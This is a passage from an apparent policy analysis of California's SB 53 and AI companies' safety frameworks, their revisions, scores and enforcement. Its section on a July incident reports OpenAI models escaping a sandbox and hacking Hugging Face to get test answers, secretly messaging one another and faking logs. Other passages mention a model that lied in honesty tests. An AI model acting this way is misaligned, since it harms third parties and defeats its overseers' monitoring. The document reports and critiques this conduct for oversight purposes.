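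The framework can also hurt the developer at trial. If the developer promised a test and skipped it, the victim's lawyer can read the promise to the jury. If the framework describes the danger that caused the harm, the developer can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. A cautious company lawyer therefore has reason to keep the framework vague, since a specific promise can lead to a state penalty and can also help a plaintiff. OpenAI's documents contain both kinds of promise, and its disputes with the watchdog group depend on whether the promise at issue is specific or vague.

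### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the document OpenAI uses to classify its models' most serious risks. A model at that level might enable significant cyber harm.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project argued that SB 53 had made the requirement legally binding.

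OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous." It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, so it considered the safeguards unnecessary.

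Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

SB 53 gives no guidance on how to read an unclear framework. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. If a court gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt instead, developers would gain from writing vague frameworks and choosing a meaning later. Krawiec argued that companies fill the gaps in vague laws to suit themselves, and under SB 53 a company also writes the text that contains the gaps.

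Explaining a rule in a safety report raises a related problem. If OpenAI had amended its framework to add the condition about autonomy, it would have had to publish a justification, which a clarification doesn't require. But if most readers would have understood the old wording to require the safeguards, the clarification had the effect of an amendment.

OpenAI's narrower reading also works only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and used tests of related abilities as proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This gives reason to doubt a finding based on proxies, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

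The good-faith exception may protect OpenAI's public statement that it was "confident" in its compliance, since a company can reasonably misread unclear wording. The exception would not excuse failing to apply safeguards that the framework did require. A court could decide either way on the published facts.

### A second framework

In May OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It states that it is the company's framework under SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the European code of practice. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements."

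OpenAI has sensible reasons for keeping two documents. California and the European Union define the risks and models they cover differently than OpenAI does, and the company may want to experiment in its internal framework without creating a legal obligation each time. But the split also lets OpenAI keep its more ambitious promises in a document that may not be enforceable under SB 53. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new framework, which fits that document's purpose of legal compliance.

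The state could argue that the Preparedness Framework is still binding, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices. But OpenAI has named the other document as its California framework, and a court might well accept that choice. If it did, OpenAI could depart from the Preparedness Framework without violating the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk would still apply, whichever document they appeared in.

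OpenAI's new framework sorts capabilities into three tiers but no longer ties specific safeguards to each one, which would make it harder for the Midas Project to repeat its February complaint. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model unless the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a real commitment, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Other passages commit it to much less. It "may" seek input from outside experts and "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations between full assessments.

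### The July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safety filters that normally stop such attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

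No published finding establishes whether the July models had reached "Critical," the highest cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, at which a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

Under the newer framework, a model belongs in the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The July models found a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. That doesn't show they could do the same to many critical systems, but it looks much like the second test. OpenAI decides for itself whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target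 and whether the strategy was "novel." The missing safety filters don't weaken the evidence, because the tiers measure what a model can do.

The answer matters because OpenAI's framework requires acceptable risk for continued development and internal use as well as release. An honest top rating before the test would have forced the company to ask whether its isolated environment was strong enough. But the framework covers internal use only "in some cases," where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight, so OpenAI could dispute whether it applied.

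State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
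- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

Nobody reported a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. KQED explained the gap partly by writing that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

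One can therefore reasonably argue that the fourth category applied. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another research group. Their late-August report found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs could well count as deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. Snow had testified before the report came out. The state could still argue that the episode did not show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase that leaves plenty of room for disagreement. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

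The narrow definition was a political choice. Legislators weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents before passing the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Wiener believes his vetoed bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed that bill, have since called for strengthening SB 53.

SB 53 still applied to the incident even though OpenAI did not have to report it within 15 days. The law also required OpenAI to follow its framework, give California summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid misleading the public about how it managed those risks.

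### The missing risk tiers

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Midas Project's September allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The group said OpenAI had published no risk tiers from its new framework for the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, the full model released in July, or GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It emphasized the lack of an assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July incident had illustrated.

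OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulation. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed to assessing each new model in four categories and assigning it a tier in each, but the framework's wording is weaker than that.

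OpenAI writes in section 2.2 that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to harmful manipulation, such as election interference. It adds that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers."

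In section 2.3 it says models covered by the framework undergo evaluations before deployment, which serve as proxies for whether their risks have reached a new tier. It also says it reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Neither statement includes the qualifier "where appropriate and practicable".

Section 4 covers publication. OpenAI says it documents its assessment results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report SB 53 requires. It also says it publishes details in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. It does not promise to publish a tier number for each category.

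| Risk category | What the framework contains | How well the September claim holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers, and a statement that OpenAI estimates this risk | Weak if the ratings under the Preparedness Framework convey the same findings |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same | Probably weak, for the same reason |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory," and a statement that OpenAI estimates this risk | Strong unless OpenAI published an equivalent assessment |
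| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Fails, because there was no tier to assign |

Another weakness of the claim about manipulation is that SB 53 does not include manipulation among the three ways a model can create a catastrophic risk, so even a broken promise about it might not violate California law. OpenAI probably included the category because the European code requires it.

For cyberattacks, the missing tier seems to be mostly a matter of labeling. The description of "Critical" closely resembles the new framework's top tier, so anyone who read that Astra was "Critical" learned roughly what they would have learned from a tier number. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment and its results but doesn't prescribe the headings.

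The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so a rating under that document could not cover this risk. OpenAI says it does estimate the risk, and evading a developer's control is one of the dangers listed in SB 53. If OpenAI made the estimate, the law required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results. Otherwise, it seems to have departed from its own framework.

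OpenAI has three possible answers. One is that using the tiers was not "appropriate and practicable," since it calls most of them exploratory. But that qualifier appears in the sentence about tiers, and OpenAI's statement that it currently estimates the risk is unqualified. It would also be hard to argue that a loss-of-control assessment was inappropriate for Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months after disclosing the July escape.

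A better answer would be that the system cards covered loss of control under other headings. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control include self-improvement, deception and the ability to evade monitoring, and the company could have reported results on each without using the phrase "loss of control". A court would then have to decide whether scattered test results amount to a summary of the assessment.

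OpenAI could also point to a separate report, since it promised to publish details in system cards "or in other reporting." Its spokesperson cited its system cards and safety frameworks in reply, but no separate document.

The absence of numbered tiers alone therefore does not prove a violation, and the Midas Project's claim, as Forlini describes it, is too broad. Its allegation about loss of control is serious, though, and OpenAI's general statement of confidence does not answer it. OpenAI could settle the allegation by identifying the assessment. If it has none, the penalty would still be small. OpenAI would owe at most $9 million, even if a court treated the three categories that have tiers as separate violations for each of the three releases.

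### Has California enforced the law?

In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. By early December the state had announced no penalty under SB 53 and no action on either of the Midas Project's complaints.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the July incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

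In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its models had already escaped. It also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

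The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. It does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still figure in the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes. The California Department of Justice also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and making misleading assurances about its safeguards, both of which resemble violations of SB 53.

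The older laws give the state some advantages over SB 53. SB 53 provides only for a capped penalty, but the state wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. Both older laws also set standards that OpenAI didn't write, so the state can show a nuisance without proving that OpenAI violated its own framework.

The suit also shows the value of the clause that preserves other laws. If SB 53 treated a published framework as full compliance with every safety duty, OpenAI could have asked the court to dismiss the case without examining how the company ran the test. Instead, OpenAI can offer its framework as evidence that it acted reasonably, and the state can use the same framework to argue that OpenAI did not.

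### Trust, and who verifies

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, offers the most developed defense of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that lawmakers risk locking in ineffective rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies have much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can verify their claims.

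This is a good argument against writing a detailed testing standard into law. If California had required a fixed list of chemical weapons questions in 2025, developers might still be running an outdated test. The disputes with OpenAI also show that disclosure can work. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its releases because the company had published both. SB 53 has made some of those promises enforceable, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

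Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have moved to organizations with a direct interest in the law. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the project, is now at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before they moved. Ziosi and colleagues also include criticism in the report, saying that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

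*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply. It predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year has largely matched that prediction. A nonprofit made both complaints about OpenAI's framework, and the public learned of the July attack from the two companies involved. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law does not require an outside audit, which might answer that question.

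The Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of internal risks, but developers write them, and no provision requires the office to check them against the developer's records or test a model. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which is broadly favorable to the law, warns that these reports may become a formality and bury the useful information. TD Bank's supervisors received years of progress reports on monitoring that the bank never put in place.

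A more basic objection is that SB 53 requires no minimum level of safety, which verifying every promise would not change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer could comply by promising little and doing exactly that. It can also weaken its promises later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. KQED reported that, according to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers including OpenAI had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

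The Carnegie argument depends on what lawmakers do with the evidence. Letting companies write the rules makes sense while the state learns which safeguards work, but much less sense as a permanent arrangement. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps to its view of the July attack, the first summary will probably leave out the best-known loss of control so far. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

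## Safety reporting at the other frontier AI developers

OpenAI's disputes with the Midas Project could reflect one company's drafting or an industry-wide habit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also write their own safety frameworks, test their own models and decide what to publish. Twelve companies have published frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, where the major American developers promised to maintain and follow them. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that are supposed to trigger extra precautions, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a summary by the evaluator METR.

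Critics often call these documents a checkbox exercise. The charge is hard to refute because a suspicious reader can interpret almost any report as support for it. A company that reports no dangerous results may be hiding them, and one that reports many may be advertising how powerful its models are. Deciding beforehand what would count as evidence makes the charge easier to test.

### What would count as a sign

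| Possible sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| A safety report is late or missing | The company finished its tests on time, but the write-up took longer | Dated test records, and whether the late reports are mostly the ones with bad results |
| A threshold loosens as models approach it | The first threshold was a guess, and experience showed it was in the wrong place | Whether the company explained the change before it needed it, and whether it ever tightens thresholds too |
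| No test result could have changed the release decision | The tests help the company design safeguards, not choose a release date | A written rule about which results stop a release, and past cases in which one did |
| Outsiders cannot check a claim | Details would help attackers or competitors | Whether the company shows the details to anyone in confidence |

The most serious of these is a test that cannot change a decision. Such a test is cosmetic even if the company runs it honestly and publishes the results on time. Outsiders also have difficulty detecting it, because companies rarely publish how they decided to release a model.

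Late reports are easier to spot but are weaker evidence of misconduct. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card. On April 2 it told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming." It had not published one a week later, though it eventually did. The delay is consistent with an innocent explanation, but in the meantime people were using the model without the information the card was supposed to give them.

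### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed study of what the frameworks contain is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research group SaferAI. It scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The study builds on an earlier SaferAI paper that adapted risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, how it reduces risk, and who is responsible.

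Each criterion has a checklist. One, for example, covers whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will." One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

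Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Setting acceptable risk | Reducing risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

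Anthropic's score of 34% means that its document contains roughly a third of what SaferAI would want to find there. It does not measure how much of the danger Anthropic controls. Stelling and colleagues did not score model cards or inspect anyone's internal practice. A careful company would therefore score badly if its document were thin, and an excellent document would earn a high score even if the company ignored it. The criteria also test whether a framework describes a process without assessing the quality of that process.

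The researchers stress that the field is young. Nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, so low scores may be natural at this stage. The field's youth explains some gaps better than others. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and nobody yet knows how to control a highly capable model reliably. But a company needs no breakthrough to appoint an internal auditor or to promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on the promise.

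A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could do much better now. They also suggest that companies with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Small differences in the scores mean little. Meta finished one point ahead of Google, but another rating project that used a wider range of evidence gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Semafor reported that Google had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's own 2024 round. That round also counted research papers and model cards, so the change in method may explain part of Meta's rise. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

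### Grades for conduct

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The same month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators, some taken from SaferAI, to assess evidence gathered up to June 3. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic received 2.66 (C+), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), Meta 1.32 (D+) and xAI 0.65 (F).

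The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic 2.67, Google 2.08, Meta 1.10 and xAI 1.17. Anthropic's and Google's scores had barely changed, Meta's had risen, and xAI's had fallen by almost half. For the first time, xAI had not returned the institute's survey, so its lower score may partly reflect how little it told the reviewers.

The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and one reviewer founded Encode, whose general counsel sided with the Midas Project against OpenAI. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators. A bigger limitation is that the institute could not verify what companies reported and had to assume it was true, so any company that embellished its safety reports has too high a grade.

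The institute criticized four developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, for retreating from their pledges to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### What companies leave out when they change the rules

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of each framework, commitment by commitment, and checked whether a reader of the company's own announcement or list of changes would have learned about each important change. The last column of the table combines changes the company never mentioned with those it mentioned too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed or in which direction.

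| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No explanation published |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

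Zhu traced eight revisions that companies had explained. The explanations failed to clearly identify 64% of the changes and left out 30% altogether. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to 48% (230 of 480). Neither figure measures safety, because one new commitment may matter more than ten old ones. Zhu also classed a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another.

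Zhu relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models to classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding about the direction of the changes. Claude may have favored Anthropic, but Anthropic still had the most weakened commitments in the table.

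Google revised its safety framework twice, in opposite directions. Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended the framework to harmful manipulation but made some thresholds vaguer. One threshold had covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as the example. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates," though Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Version 3.1, published in April 2026 as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), strengthened more commitments than it weakened. In Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), the company's safety researchers wrote that they had "substantially strengthened" the framework, which is a fair description of version 3.1 but not of version 3.0.

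California's SB 53 does not solve this problem, because it requires a company to justify a revision but not to list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every important change and its direction. A marked-up copy would show the changes automatically. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode that has Gemini 3 reason longer about hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations, according to Gallagher's article for the group, *AI companies are testing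 the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its existing evaluations applied. It had published those in November in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had also run further evaluations and that they showed the update was safe to release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on that newer model all along.

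Google's first answer is weak because the rule depends on performance, not on whether the underlying model is new. A model that reasons for longer may also become better at planning a cyberattack. Google should have shown that it had tested Gemini 3 Pro in an equally powerful mode, because then the old evaluations would still be relevant. In Google's favor, the jump from 31.1% to 84.6% probably exaggerates the effect of the update, since it compares Deep Think with the standard model rather than with the previous Deep Think.

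The second answer, if true, would satisfy the rule, because the quoted passage requires Google to evaluate the update but not to publish the results. Google gave no dates, methods or scores, so nobody outside Google can check the answer. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that outside groups such as Apollo Research had tested Gemini 3, but those tests came before the update.

Gallagher's suspicion fits the timing, but it is still an inference. It matters because SB 53 would have required a separate transparency report for a new model, so the missing report could be a legal problem as well as a broken promise.

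### xAI's honesty limit

In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August xAI published the final framework, without those thresholds.

One would expect this sequence if xAI removed the limit because its model had reached it. xAI could reply that the draft was not binding and that the final version strengthened some commitments. But it has never published an explanation for any revision, so outsiders have no stated reason to weigh against the obvious one.

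The August framework did contain one unusually clear rule. According to Gallagher, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

An exception for specialized tools could be sensible, but xAI's answer would be much stronger if the company had written the exception into its framework beforehand. Gallagher argues that a model that acts on its own, as coding tools often do, may pose a greater risk of loss of control. A dishonest coding model could report that a program passed tests that the model never ran.

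xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The innocent explanation is that xAI improved the model until it passed, which is what a limit is for. But a score that close to the line proves little. If a test has 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, so 49% and 51% are practically the same result. xAI could settle the matter by repeating the test with new questions.

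The limit was also lenient, because a model could lie in almost half its answers and pass. More generally, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. If they are right, even an accurate test result did not have to affect a release.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards. The first version, from 2023, also committed it to manage its finances to be able to afford a pause. Anthropic had dropped that second promise by early 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted this with concern in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, since no other company had made such a promise. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer committed the company to pause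 regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic defended the change openly. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. In an updated version of their study, Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's lengthy explanation as proof that companies can revise frameworks more transparently than xAI and Google did.

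Karnofsky's remark is valuable because insiders rarely describe this problem. A developer that must stop work after a bad test result has a reason to find a good one. The German banks that held less capital by estimating risk as low had a similar incentive. Anthropic reduced the pressure on its testing by removing the requirement to stop. It may test more honestly as a result, but it will be required to do less when it finds something dangerous. Banking regulators kept capital requirements tied to banks' risk estimates and used an output floor to limit how much capital a low estimate could save.

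Anthropic's explanation was also incomplete. Zhu found that it did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 important changes and did not mention 27 of them at all. One of the 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic moved other commitments, on security audits, to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Like OpenAI, it now has one document for the law and another for its voluntary promises. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The document lists its changes over time, but readers cannot check the list because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions.

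### Meta's comparison with its competitors

In the version SaferAI scored, the weakness in Meta's framework is that a threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If Meta's tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a toxin, but a competitor's model could already do the same, the result would not trigger the threshold. Meta could run the test perfectly and publish every detail, and the framework still would not require it to act on the result.

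The argument for this rule is that Meta would prevent little harm by holding back something criminals can get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also warned that fixed limits might let less careful companies take over the market. But if every company measures itself against the others, the whole industry can become less safe without any company breaking its own rules. The long chains of predicates behind some medical devices have the same weakness. Google's September 2025 framework also let the company justify a release that would add little to the risk competitors had already created, and Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards on similar grounds.

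Meta's 2026 revision of its framework looks less like a retreat than the other companies' major revisions. It added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, but its list of changes clearly identified only a third of them. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with describing threats in more detail but criticized it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermines its whistleblower policy. Employees are among the few people who could report that Meta was ignoring its framework.

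### Tests that changed a release

Bad test results have sometimes led AI companies to adopt expensive safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models might help create biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The safeguards included tighter security and real-time monitoring, and the disclosures could help someone who later sues. A company that published safety reports only for show would have had every reason to avoid the expense and legal risk by finding its model harmless.

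Anthropic has also published research in which one of its own models tried to subvert its operators' goals. Collman and colleagues complain that just a couple of months earlier, the company's policy had treated this behavior as a future risk. The decision to publish also matters, because a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to release such research.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the systems that developers themselves judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. That same year, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 and directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. Those government restrictions show that officials were willing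 to intervene, but they are not evidence that the companies' frameworks worked.

Once a model is public, outsiders can also test some of its safeguards directly, much as Soltes tested corporate hotlines by contacting them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI found that safeguards against dangerous misuse were far stronger on the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested than on those from Google and xAI. Differences that large are hard to explain if safety work is equally cosmetic at every developer.

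### Weak rules and broken rules

A company can follow a poor safety framework faithfully or ignore a good one. Both may look like checkbox compliance from outside, but they need different remedies. A regulator can punish a company for breaking its own rules, as SB 53 allows, but if the rules require too little, someone has to write better ones.

SaferAI's scores measure only the quality of companies' safety frameworks, while the Midas Project's complaints mostly concern whether companies follow them. xAI does worst by these measures, because its framework scored lowest of the four and it released a model that exceeded the company's own stated limit. Anthropic has the best framework of the four, and it weakened the framework's central promise publicly rather than secretly breaking it. The main doubt about Google is whether it did the evaluations it says it did. Meta's thresholds may have left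 it free to release almost anything its competitors had already matched, and there is little public evidence about how faithfully it follows the rest of its framework.

An audit could overturn any of these judgments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose International AI Safety Report drew on more than 100 experts, found that outside assessments of compliance remain limited and that the industry has no standardized external audits. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A company could therefore follow a good framework, report its results truthfully and still miss a dangerous capability.

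Counting broken promises would not produce a fair ranking either. xAI's clearest rule set a limit of 50%, so anyone could see that a score of 71.9% broke it. Google's September 2025 framework said the company's safety arguments for a model "may be updated if deemed necessary," and it is hard to imagine what would violate that. If critics and regulators penalize only broken promises, companies will learn to make vaguer ones.

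## Whether outside auditors solve the problem

An auditor with access to Google's records could quickly establish whether the company ran the extra Deep Think evaluations it says it ran, and an auditor at OpenAI could find out whether the company assessed Astra for loss of control. Outside audits would settle many such disputes if the auditor looks hard and reports honestly. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from factories in India.

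### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant traditionally chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

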